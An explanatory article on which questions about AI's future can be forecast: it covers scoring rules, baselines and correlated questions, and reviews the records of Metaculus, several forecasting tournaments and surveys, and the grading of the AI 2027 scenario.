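# Which questions about the future of AI can be forecast

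## What it means for a question to be forecastable

AI forecasting means predicting how artificial intelligence and its effects will develop, in a form that someone can later check. People forecast things such as the computing power used to train AI systems, scores on standard tests, company revenue, new laws, public opinion and the date when machines will match people at most kinds of work. Some forecasters extend a past trend by formula, while others rely on their own judgement or that of a crowd in a survey, tournament or prediction market.

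Enough of these forecasts have now resolved to compare them with what happened, but the results are easy to misinterpret. A forecast can be accurate because the quantity hardly changed, and a forecast that missed may still have been the best anyone could make. According to the textbook chapter *What Can Be Forecast?*, predictability depends on how well people understand the factors behind an event and on how much unexplained variation remains. Most questions about AI are harder to forecast than the time of tomorrow's sunrise and easier than exchange rates. Judging how forecastable they are requires a rule for settling the outcome, a score, and something to compare the score with.

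### Two questions about 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) asked people around the turn of 2025 what the best score on FrontierMath would be by 31 December 2025. FrontierMath is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems) made up of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. The median answer was 40%. Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, later put the outcome at 40.7%.

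The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked its crowd a different sort of question about the same year. In *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes...*, it asked how likely a federal AI law was to pass before 1 January 2026. The crowd's final forecast was 1%, and no such law passed.

To resolve a question is to settle it by a stated rule and source. The law question would resolve yes only if Congress passed a bill and the president signed it, or Congress overrode a veto. The text had to name AI explicitly and create binding requirements, such as mandatory safety standards or prohibited uses. Executive orders, research funding and study committees did not count. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, prohibits publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones (Steptoe, 2026). The RAND Forecasting Initiative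 had classed it beforehand as a measure about content rather than about AI systems. If the question had asked only for "a law concerning AI", it would have resolved yes instead of no.

Questions about numbers can be hard to resolve consistently because different tests can give different results. The survey gave FrontierMath's starting value as 24%, from OpenAI's internal test of its model o3, but Epoch AI resolved the question with its own tests, on which o3 scored only about 18.7%. Some questions never resolve. Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for persuasion, but in April 2025 the company removed that category from its framework. People or software also sometimes resolve a question wrongly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1% to 5% for questions that an automated search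 system had resolved. For an event with a probability of 1%, that error rate is at least as large as the forecast.

A forecast for the law question is a single probability. A forecast for a numerical question can also be an interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, often 80%. Epoch AI counted 132 valid 80% intervals from respondents for FrontierMath, of which 76.5% contained the outcome. For the combined revenue of three AI companies, 57.7% of 111 such intervals did. Each percentage summarizes many people's forecasts of one outcome, so a low percentage may reflect one surprise that most respondents missed. Judging one person's intervals requires many questions.

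### Scoring rules and calibration

The usual score for a probability is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and n is the number of questions. Lower scores are better. The 1% forecast on the AI law scored 0.0001, but would have scored 0.98 if the law had passed.

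Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose someone believes the probability is q but states p. Their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The second term is zero only when p equals q, so stating anything other than q makes the expected score worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule with this property strictly proper. The first term, q(1 − q), doesn't depend on the stated forecast. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. An average Brier score therefore depends on both the forecaster's skill and the uncertainty of the events, so scores from two different sets of questions are weak evidence of who forecast better.

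For a forecast of a number, the counterpart is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

F(y) is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome being y or less, x is the actual outcome, and 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 for values of y at or above x and 0 below. The formula scores the implied yes-or-no forecast at every possible threshold and adds up the scores. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the result is in the same units as the quantity being forecast, and that it reduces to the absolute error when the forecast is a single exact number. A forecast of exactly 40% on FrontierMath therefore scores 0.7 percentage points. A bell curve centred on 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points scores 2.4, because it gave some probability to values far from the outcome. Had the outcome been 60%, the exact forecast would have scored 20 and the bell curve 14.5.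 Lower scores are better, so stating uncertainty slightly worsens the score when the central estimate is close to the outcome but improves it by more when the estimate is far off.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so events given 70% should happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is valuable, but a forecaster can achieve it without being informative. Paleka and colleagues describe a conclave with 100 cardinals and 100 questions of the form "Will this cardinal become pope?" Someone who answers 1% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which cardinal is more likely to win. Someone else gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Their calibration is worse, since one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but their forecast is more useful. It also has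 a better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the uniform 1% (lower is better). The second forecast is sharper, which is Gneiting and Raftery's term for more concentrated, and they hold that a forecaster should be as sharp as calibration allows.

### Baselines and the skill score

A score of 0.0085 means little until one knows what a forecaster with no insight would have got. The skill score makes the comparison explicit:

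Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

A skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that only matches the baseline, and negative for one that does worse. The score therefore depends on the choice of baseline, and four baselines are in common use.

Chance is the most lenient baseline. On yes-or-no questions it means always forecasting 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens (lower is better). The base rate is the share of similar questions that resolve yes. If 20% of them do, always forecasting 20% scores 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16, without any thought about individual questions. A forecaster who scores 0.15 on that set has a skill score of 0.40 against chance but only 0.06 against the base rate, so the choice of baseline can determine whether the same forecasts look impressive. The base rate has to come from earlier questions, because nobody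 knew the share in the current set when the forecasts were due.

The no-change baseline assumes that a quantity keeps its latest known value or that the status quo continues. Forecasting a 0% chance of change on every question in the set above scores 0.20, which is worse than forecasting 20% on every question. On the law question alone, the 0% forecast scored a perfect 0, very slightly better than the crowd's 1%.

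A trend baseline extends the past rate of change by formula. For quantities that multiply, such as computing power, analysts usually extend the trend on a logarithmic scale. For test scores, which cannot pass 100%, they use the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), where equal steps become smaller percentage-point gains near the ceiling. The method needs a long enough record. The best FrontierMath score had risen from 2% to 24% within about a month. One more step of the same size on the log-odds scale would take it to 83%, and two would take it to 99%, but it rose by less than a third of such a step in all of 2025. With a record that short, the trend line depends almost entirely on which two points the analyst picks, so the analyst should fix the period and the scale before the outcomes are known.

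A debate about the record of Metaculus, a large public forecasting platform, depended on this choice. Critics had described its crowd's forecasts on AI as near chance. Metaculus answered with 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, on which the crowd scored 0.207, against 0.25 for always saying 50%, a skill score of 0.17. It added, correctly, that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores close to 0.25 when the events are close to coin tosses. But a forecaster can beat chance by knowing only how often such questions resolve yes. If 30% of those questions had resolved yes, always saying 30% would have scored 0.21, about the same as the crowd.

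Metaculus also reported that the crowd did better on 88 numerical questions. Its CRPS was 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast spread evenly over each question's permitted range, which gives a skill score of 0.44. This comparison is less reliable than it looks because whoever sets the range also determines much of the baseline score. On a range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the even spread scores 0.083 if the outcome falls in the middle and 0.333 if it falls at an end.

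An average score can also favor the forecaster who is worse at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event but gives every coin toss a 50% chance averages about 0.125. One who can't tell which rare events will happen but improves the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, and ranks higher because lower scores are better. The first forecaster would be more useful to anyone who worries mainly about unlikely disasters.

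### Relative absolute error

When forecasters give a single number rather than a distribution, a simpler ratio will do. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, proposed the relative absolute error:

Relative absolute error = |forecast − outcome| ÷ |latest known value − outcome|

Below 1, the forecast beat no change. Above 1, the forecaster would have done better to repeat the latest figure.

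For FrontierMath, the latest value was 24%, the forecast was 40% and the outcome was 40.7%. The ratio of the forecast's error to the actual change was therefore 0.7 ÷ 16.7, or 0.04. The same respondents also forecast the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup polls. The latest share was 0.45%, the median forecast was 2% and the outcome was 0.625%, so the ratio was 1.375 ÷ 0.175, or about 8.

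| Question for the end of 2025 | Latest value | Forecast | Outcome | Relative absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.04 |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | about 8 |

The two errors are fairly close in percentage points, at 0.7 and 1.4. The ratios differ by a factor of nearly 200 because the FrontierMath score changed a lot and the polling figure barely changed. Any FrontierMath forecast between 24% and 57.4% would have beaten a forecast of no change, while a forecast on the polling question had to be between 0.45% and 0.80%.

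The FrontierMath ratio makes the respondents look more accurate than they were, because the median combines answers from before and after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. According to Epoch AI, the earlier group's median was about 30 points too low and the later group's about 10 points too high. The later group's ratio alone is about 0.6, so its forecast was still better than assuming no change, but not remarkably accurate. The polling ratio is sensitive to the starting value because its denominator is very small. It falls from about 8 to 5.6 if the starting value is the September-to-December average of 0.38%, which Epoch AI also gives.

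Armstrong and Collopy foresaw this weakness. The ratio is infinite if the no-change forecast is exactly right, so they replaced values below 0.01 with 0.01 and values above 10 with 10, and averaged the ratios with the geometric mean. On the two questions here, the ordinary mean is about 4, which makes the forecasts look dismal, while the geometric mean is about 0.6, which makes them look respectable. Two questions are too few to show which impression is right. The ratio also doesn't measure an error's consequences. Armstrong and Collopy warn that relative measures are a poor guide for managers because cutting an error from 40 to 20 counts the same as cutting it from 10 to 5.

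### A predictable quantity and a skilled forecaster

The law and polling questions show that a good score doesn't necessarily mean a skilled forecaster. The crowd's forecast on the law was 1% in both August and December, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. That was nearly perfect, but anyone who assumed that Congress would go on as before did equally well. The outcome was predictable, so the forecast is no evidence of skill. The status quo was also a good guide on the polling question, but the respondents departed from it and did worse.

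Gneiting and Raftery warn more generally that comparing scores across different situations confuses how predictable the events were with how well the forecaster performed. Separating predictability from performance gives four possible cases. In these cases, "trend" includes a flat trend, where the status quo continues.

| | Judgement adds to the trend | Judgement adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Trend holds** | The formula is close, and forecasters narrow the range or time the next step better | The formula is enough, and forecasters match it or do worse |
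| **Trend fails** | Forecasters foresee the break, or at least lean the right way | The outcome surprises the formula and the forecasters alike |

Only the left-hand column is evidence of skill. When the trend holds, forecasters have little room to show skill because the formula has already removed most of the error. Trend breaks offer more room, but they are rare, and a forecaster who always predicts a break will eventually be right about one. It is somewhat generous to place the late respondents on FrontierMath in the lower left. They had just seen the best score jump from 2% to 24% and did not assume another such jump. Their forecast was off by 10 points, while a trend line that repeated the jump once was off by 42. The upper right is good enough for a reader who only wants to know the future, because a free formula provides the forecast, but someone deciding whether to pay a panel of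 experts needs evidence of skill.

### Why many questions can amount to few tests

A forecaster's skill shows only over many questions, and it is particularly hard to judge in AI because both forecasts and outcomes tend to be correlated across questions. Binksmith and colleagues found that answers submitted after o3 was announced, while the survey was open, were generally higher, and that a respondent's answers to most questions were correlated. Epoch AI notes that results on the survey's five benchmarks are also strongly correlated, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying capability. The correlation is not perfect, since the median forecast for 2025 was 7 points too high on a software benchmark and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity one. Still, a single unexpected advance can make a cautious forecaster wrong on a dozen questions at once, and these errors are closer to one mistake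 than to twelve independent ones.

Statisticians have a formula for the loss. If every pair of questions has correlation ρ, then n questions carry as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies it to repeated answers from a language model and draws out an awkward consequence: however large n grows, the result never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, fifty questions are worth 4.6 independent ones, and no number of further questions would bring the total above 5. The correlation that matters is between the forecaster's errors, since a shared movement that everyone expected does no harm.

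To see how far luck could move the crowd's score, Metaculus simulated its 64 questions as though each resolved independently. Even under that assumption, a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. If each pair of outcomes had a correlation of only 0.1, the 64 questions would be as informative as about 9 independent ones, and the margin of error would be 2.7 times as wide.

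Metaculus later addressed this problem in *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond*, which gives the example of 15 questions on which countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox. If the virus spreads, many resolve yes, and if it does not, nearly all resolve no, so the set should count as more than one question but fewer than 15. Metaculus proposed giving each question in a group of N logically related questions a weight of log₂(N + 1) ÷ (N + 1), so six such questions count as 2.4 in total. The formula is a convention, and Metaculus concedes that the right weights are often a matter of opinion. In a tournament for forecasting programs, weighting moved one entrant from 13th place to 6th and another from 18th to 36th.

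When questions are correlated, a contest can also reward forecasters for overstating their confidence. Suppose the answers to ten questions all depend on whether AI progress speeds up next year, and the chance of that is 50%. An honest forecaster who says 50% on each question is certain to score 0.25. A gambler who says 100% on each has an equal chance of scoring a perfect 0 or the worst possible 1. The gambler's average of 0.5 is much worse, but in a contest with many entrants, some gambler will have guessed right and will finish first. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. The winner on a single year of AI questions may therefore be whoever assumed the right speed of progress and applied it to every question. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters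 over several separate periods, each with a new starting date, so that no single surprise can decide the results of more than one period.

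## The forecasting exercises that can now be scored

Most of the AI forecasts that can now be scored come from a handful of projects. The Metaculus platform gathers forecasts continuously from volunteers. Other projects put a fixed list of questions to a chosen group, such as researchers who publish at leading AI conferences or superforecasters (people who were highly accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions). One group of writers published a detailed scenario of the years to 2027 and later graded it themselves. The projects began in different years and tested different people, but they forecast overlapping periods, so their results are only partly independent.

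### Metaculus's general record

In 2023, Metaculus defended its record with an analysis of 152 resolved AI questions. The 64 yes-or-no questions had attracted 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people, and the 88 numerical questions had attracted 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 people. Many of the questions were about funding for AI companies, export bans, hardware or the popularity of research fields, and had little to do with the abilities of AI systems.

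Metaculus scored two summaries of these forecasts. The Community Prediction is a median that weights forecasts by when people made them. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with a good record, then extremises the result (pushes it further from 50%). Each summary's score is an average over the whole time a question was open, so a forecast that stood for two days counts twice as much as one that stood for a day. This is a harder test than scoring only the last forecast, because news often reveals the answer shortly before a question closes.

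| Summary and question type | Score (lower is better) | Score of chance baseline | Skill against chance | Skill against a 37% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community, yes-or-no | 0.207 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Metaculus Prediction, yes-or-no | 0.182 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Community, numerical | 0.096 | 0.172 | 0.44 | n/a |
| Metaculus Prediction, numerical | 0.103 | 0.172 | 0.40 | n/a |

The last column uses the base rate instead of chance as the benchmark. The closest available estimate of that rate is about 37%, the share that resolved yes in a smaller set of the platform's AI questions that had resolved by March 2023. If the same share of the 64 questions resolved yes, someone who always forecast 37% would have scored 0.23. The community still beats this benchmark, but by much less than it beats chance.

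On the smaller set, the community scored 0.237, no better than the base rate, while the weighted Metaculus Prediction scored 0.168. The critics had relied on this set, and Metaculus reasonably objected that it left out many questions. Together, the two sets are weak evidence that the community had skill on yes-or-no questions about AI. The evidence for the Metaculus Prediction is better because it beat the base rate on both sets, although the sets overlap.

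Extremising helped on yes-or-no questions but not on numerical ones. A Metaculus researcher explained that the community had already been overconfident on the numerical AI questions it got most wrong, so making those forecasts more confident worsened the scores. Otherwise, the community's record was stronger on numerical questions than on yes-or-no ones. When Metaculus repeatedly resampled its 88 questions at random, the community scored as badly as the baseline less than 0.1% of the time. That calculation treats the questions as independent, and the baseline depends on the range the question writer allowed.

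### The AI Progress tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus, which ran them as a tournament with prize money. The 111 questions had time horizons of six months to more than six years, and 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Each of those 69 had between 25 and 100 forecasters.

The published results use the log score. For a numerical question, this is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability density that the forecast gave the actual outcome and the density that an even spread over the permitted range would have given it. Higher scores are better, unlike with the Brier score and CRPS, and a score of 0 means the forecast did no better than the even spread. The Metaculus Prediction averaged 0.701 when the questions closed, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site. About 70% of the forecasts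 scored above 0.

Metaculus objected to this comparison on two grounds. Many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site. Forecasters on a typical question can keep updating until the answer is nearly known, so its score at closing will be higher whatever their skill. Metaculus also thought the 70% figure misleading, because even a perfect forecast can lose to an even spread. For the total of two dice, for example, the even spread gives each of the 11 possible totals a probability of 1 in 11, but the true probabilities of 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 are lower. Those six totals come up a third of the time, so someone who knows the exact odds beats the even spread only two-thirds of the time.

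The first objection makes the gap between 0.701 and 2.17 hard to interpret, because the closing dates account for an unknown part of it. An average of 0.701 is still low enough to show that these forecasts were not very informative. An earlier Metaculus series on AI, with forecasts from some of the site's best users and from AI safety experts, averaged 1.766, but only 11 of the series' numerical questions had resolved.

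The tournament's most useful result is that forecasters erred in different directions on different subjects. They expected too little progress on benchmarks, too much growth in computing power and too many research papers. They also set economic indicators slightly too high, though by no more than chance could explain. If forecasts are unbiased, a tenth of outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distributions, another tenth in the next, and so on. The 69 outcomes passed this test when pooled, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. When a forecast was too high, it was often far too high, with the outcome more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

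Some of these questions were poor measures of AI progress. Those on computing power relied partly on the TOP500 list of supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations and do little AI training. The number of new papers over six months depends heavily on conference deadlines. Most questions had resolved before, or soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the results come from a period when AI had much less money and public attention.

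Forecasts for questions that resolved within a year of closing scored about the same as forecasts for questions that took around two years. But with 69 correlated questions, a moderate effect could easily go undetected, and the result is not evidence about forecasts for ten or twenty years ahead. The number of forecasters also made no measurable difference, perhaps because going from 25 people to 100 adds little.

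A Metaculus researcher asked whether the pattern by category was a real bias or a chance result that would disappear in the next batch of benchmark questions. Later exercises, with other participants and newer benchmarks, help answer this.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who were good at forecasting a few years ahead held particular views about threats to humanity over the rest of the century.

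Of the 172 questions asked, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. These included questions on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI, so the AI record rests on only a small part of the 38. The next large group resolves in 2030.

The institute expressed accuracy in standard deviations from the median participant, which shows how groups rank but not how large their errors were. It also compared participants with a sample of the educated public and with two formulas, one assuming no change and one extending the trend.

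As in the Metaculus tournament, participants gave low probabilities to AI benchmark scores that systems went on to reach. The same people expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't generally pessimistic about technology. This makes it more likely that the error has something to do with AI benchmarks.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

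The AI Digest survey, which supplied the FrontierMath and polling examples in the previous section, had a much more uniform set of respondents. Epoch AI counted 421, most of whom came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Among all respondents, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, most of them with five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

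The survey had 11 questions about where things would stand at the end of 2025. Five were about scores on benchmarks related to AI research, four were about OpenAI's official ratings of how dangerous its models were, and two were about revenue and public concern. Only ten could be resolved, because OpenAI had abolished the category that the other one covered. A public leaderboard ranked respondents.

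Respondents could add an 80% interval to each numerical forecast. Epoch AI's figures for the seven numerical questions add up to 906 valid intervals, of which about 77% contained the outcome. That is close to the 80% expected of well-calibrated forecasters, but the share varied widely by question, from 58% on revenue to 87% on a software benchmark. Forecasters can look well calibrated overall if they are too confident about some quantities and too cautious about others.

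The benchmark results fit the earlier pattern only loosely. The median forecast was clearly too low on two benchmarks, too high on one and almost exactly right on two. These respondents expected fast progress and were forecasting only a year ahead, and either fact could explain why they did better than participants in the 2022 tournament.

### The LEAP panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a more ambitious project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to the same people every month and will continue until 2028. The panel has more than 300 experts, including 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.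 It weights the public's answers to match the US population, but most of this group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, so they may be more attentive than average.

The questions cover benchmarks, scientific discovery, employment, electricity use, investment and many other subjects, with resolution dates from the end of 2025 to 2040. Panellists also explain their reasoning, and they wrote 1.7 million words of it in the first three rounds. Because the panel stays the same, researchers can see in later rounds who changed their minds and whether the changes improved their forecasts.

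Some LEAP questions have no outside source to settle them, so the panel will decide the answer. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of panellists would, in December 2030, choose each as the closest match to reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected its report after readers pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecaster who thinks 30% of panellists will choose the slow scenario answers 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that share.

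The institute has not yet had time to score most of the panel's forecasts. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the panel in August 2025, published an early comparison of some forecasts with outcomes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He covered five quantities: scores on two benchmarks, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, the use of AI at work, and revenue. Progress mostly exceeded the typical forecast. Todd chose these comparisons from a much longer list and gave no average score, so they are better evidence about the five quantities than about the panel's overall accuracy.

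### Surveys of published AI researchers

The surveys of AI researchers have the largest samples and the longest horizons. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has led four of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports two of these. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents who had published at either of two leading conferences. The 2023 survey expanded to six publication venues and had 2,778 respondents.

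Both surveys asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks. The 2023 survey listed 39, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. Each respondent saw four, chosen at random, so each task received about 250 estimates. Each estimate consisted of three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averaged the curves into one group forecast.

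The wording of the question had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone within a fixed number of years, and the other half gave the number of years until it reached a fixed probability. When the 2023 survey asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years and the second group's within 17. The published forecast combines both, so if it turns out to be wrong by a decade, it will be hard to tell how much of the error came from the researchers' beliefs and how much from the wording.

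Some of the surveys' forecasts are also difficult to resolve because a task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory tries. A working system proves that a task is feasible, but a task may be feasible even if nobody has built a system to do it.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 15% of the roughly 20,000 people contacted for the 2023 survey responded. The organisers paid respondents, and the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on AI's dangers would not be more likely to reply. Women still responded at 66% of the overall rate and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates at 84%, and both groups' answers differed somewhat from the average. These gaps are too small to change the main results much.

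A more serious limitation is that the respondents are experts in building AI, which doesn't make them experts in predicting it. Grace and colleagues make this point, and AI Impacts sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. The surveys are still a valuable record of what the field expected, and because most questions stay the same between rounds, they show how expectations changed as the technology improved.

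### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

A scenario is a forecast that describes one path in detail instead of giving probabilities. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues), published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and quickly become far more capable than people. The scenario can be checked because it includes figures for computing power, benchmark scores and revenue, among other things.

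The story uses 2027 because its authors thought it was the single most likely year (the mode). Their medians were somewhat later, so they thought it more likely than not that events would run behind the story. A finding that events ran behind it is therefore not evidence against their beliefs.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, published a first assessment of it, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Their method is to write a concrete scenario, wait, compare it with events, and then adjust the rest of the forecast according to how fast events have moved. For the comparison, they gave each numerical prediction a pace. A pace of 1 means the quantity moved as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. If a company took eight months to reach a revenue figure that it reaches in six months in the scenario, the pace would be about 0.75.

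They concluded that the world was moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In a note added in July 2026, they raised the estimate to about 75% based on newer data. They also judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on pace, including the arrival of AI agents that impressed people in demonstrations but were unreliable in practice.

The overall figure depends heavily on the averaging method. The 65% comes from grouping the predictions by subject and then combining the groups, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher, according to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly growing about as fast as in the scenario.

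Suppose, as a simplified example, that all seven predictions about computing power have a pace of 1 and the other eight, spread over four more subjects, have a pace of 0.5. The average over the 15 predictions is 0.73, but the average over the five subjects is 0.6, because computing power then counts for a fifth of the total instead of almost half. Neither average is more correct in general. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average by subject because they are fairly confident about the growth of computing power and much less sure what abilities a given amount of computing power will produce.

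A forecast's score also depends on which version of it is compared with reality. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the programming tasks they can complete. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as their 2025 model had implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. The same data can therefore make the forecast look accurate or about 50% too fast. Progress relative to the forecast was slowest for how much AI speeds up AI research, partly because the original estimate for early 2025 was too high. The AI Futures Project, their organisation, explained that it had published the scenario before a METR study of programmers showed that the effect at that time was smaller than people believed. Its estimate for late 2025 was about equal to its original estimate for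 the start of the year, so there seemed to have been little progress.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. Part of the difference from February arises because they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. The benchmark predictions included one of the scenario's clearest overestimates, so removing them would tend to raise the average even if nothing in the world had changed.

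The last step turns the pace into a new date. The scenario's key events take place in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029, the range Lifland and Kokotajlo gave in February. The calculation assumes that the pace so far will continue and that it also applies to events of a different kind.

By November that assumption looked doubtful for at least one important quantity. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which was five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. The new figure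 rests on one report about one company, and METR's range for the total speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3 times. Still, the average pace, which was below 1, had not indicated that the quantity most important to the scenario would get ahead of the scenario's schedule.

### What the samples can show

| Exercise | Who forecast | What has resolved | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus AI questions, to 2023 | Volunteers | 152 questions | Varied |
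| AI Progress tournament | 25 to 100 volunteers per question | 69 of 111 questions by June 2023 | Six months to over six years |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 169 specialists and superforecasters | 38 of 172 questions by mid-2025, on several subjects | A few years to the end of the century |
| AI Digest survey | 421 mostly junior respondents | 10 of 11 questions | One year |
| LEAP panel | Over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the public | A small share so far | Months to 2040 |
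| Researcher survey, 2023 | 2,778 published researchers | Some of 39 tasks | Years to decades |
| AI 2027 scenario | Five authors | 15 numerical predictions in the first grading | About three years |

The organisers of all these exercises chose questions that seemed important and uncertain, leaving out those with obvious answers. An exercise with many benchmark questions will make forecasters look too cautious about AI, while one with many questions on computing power or publications may make them look too excited. Overall averages are therefore less informative than the results for each quantity.

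The questions that have resolved so far are also not a random sample of those asked, particularly when they concern the date of an event. Suppose researchers expected two tasks to become feasible in 2030, and AI does one in 2026 and the other in 2034. Their forecasts were right on average, but anyone who checks at the end of 2026 will find one forecast that was four years too late and another that can't be scored yet. Any early count of feats that AI has already achieved will therefore make it look as if forecasters underestimated the speed of progress, even if they were unbiased.

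The same problem affects forecasts of a number for a fixed date when someone checks them early. Several forecasts in Todd's comparison were for the end of 2026, and Todd checked them in October. If a benchmark score has already passed the forecast, the forecast was too low, but if it hasn't, the forecast may still turn out right. The AI Digest survey avoids this bias because all its questions were due on the same day.

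The forecasters were not a random sample either, so a good result from one of these groups is evidence only about people like them. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), surveys of experts may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. The AI Digest's respondents expected faster progress than most people do. It is less clear how much this affects accuracy. The respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 scored about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later, so strong views about the long run may matter little for a forecast of the next year.

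Incentives also differ between the exercises, but their effect is hard to isolate. The Metaculus tournament offered prizes and scored worse than the rest of the site, probably more because of its questions than because of the prizes. People who publish scenarios and predictions gain attention from them and often grade them themselves. The annual State of AI Report, for example, grades its own predictions for the coming year and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69. Whether that 48% hit rate is good depends on how bold the predictions were, which can't be judged without a probability for each one.

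Results that recur in several exercises deserve more weight because the exercises' samples have different flaws. Forecasts of benchmark scores were too low in the Metaculus tournament, in the 2022 persuasion tournament, and on both of the LEAP benchmarks that Todd checked, but they were mixed in the AI Digest survey. A quirk of one group of forecasters is unlikely to explain the low forecasts, but a run of unexpectedly fast progress could, because all four exercises took place within about six years and the forecast periods of the last three overlapped.

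## Computing power, spending and algorithmic efficiency

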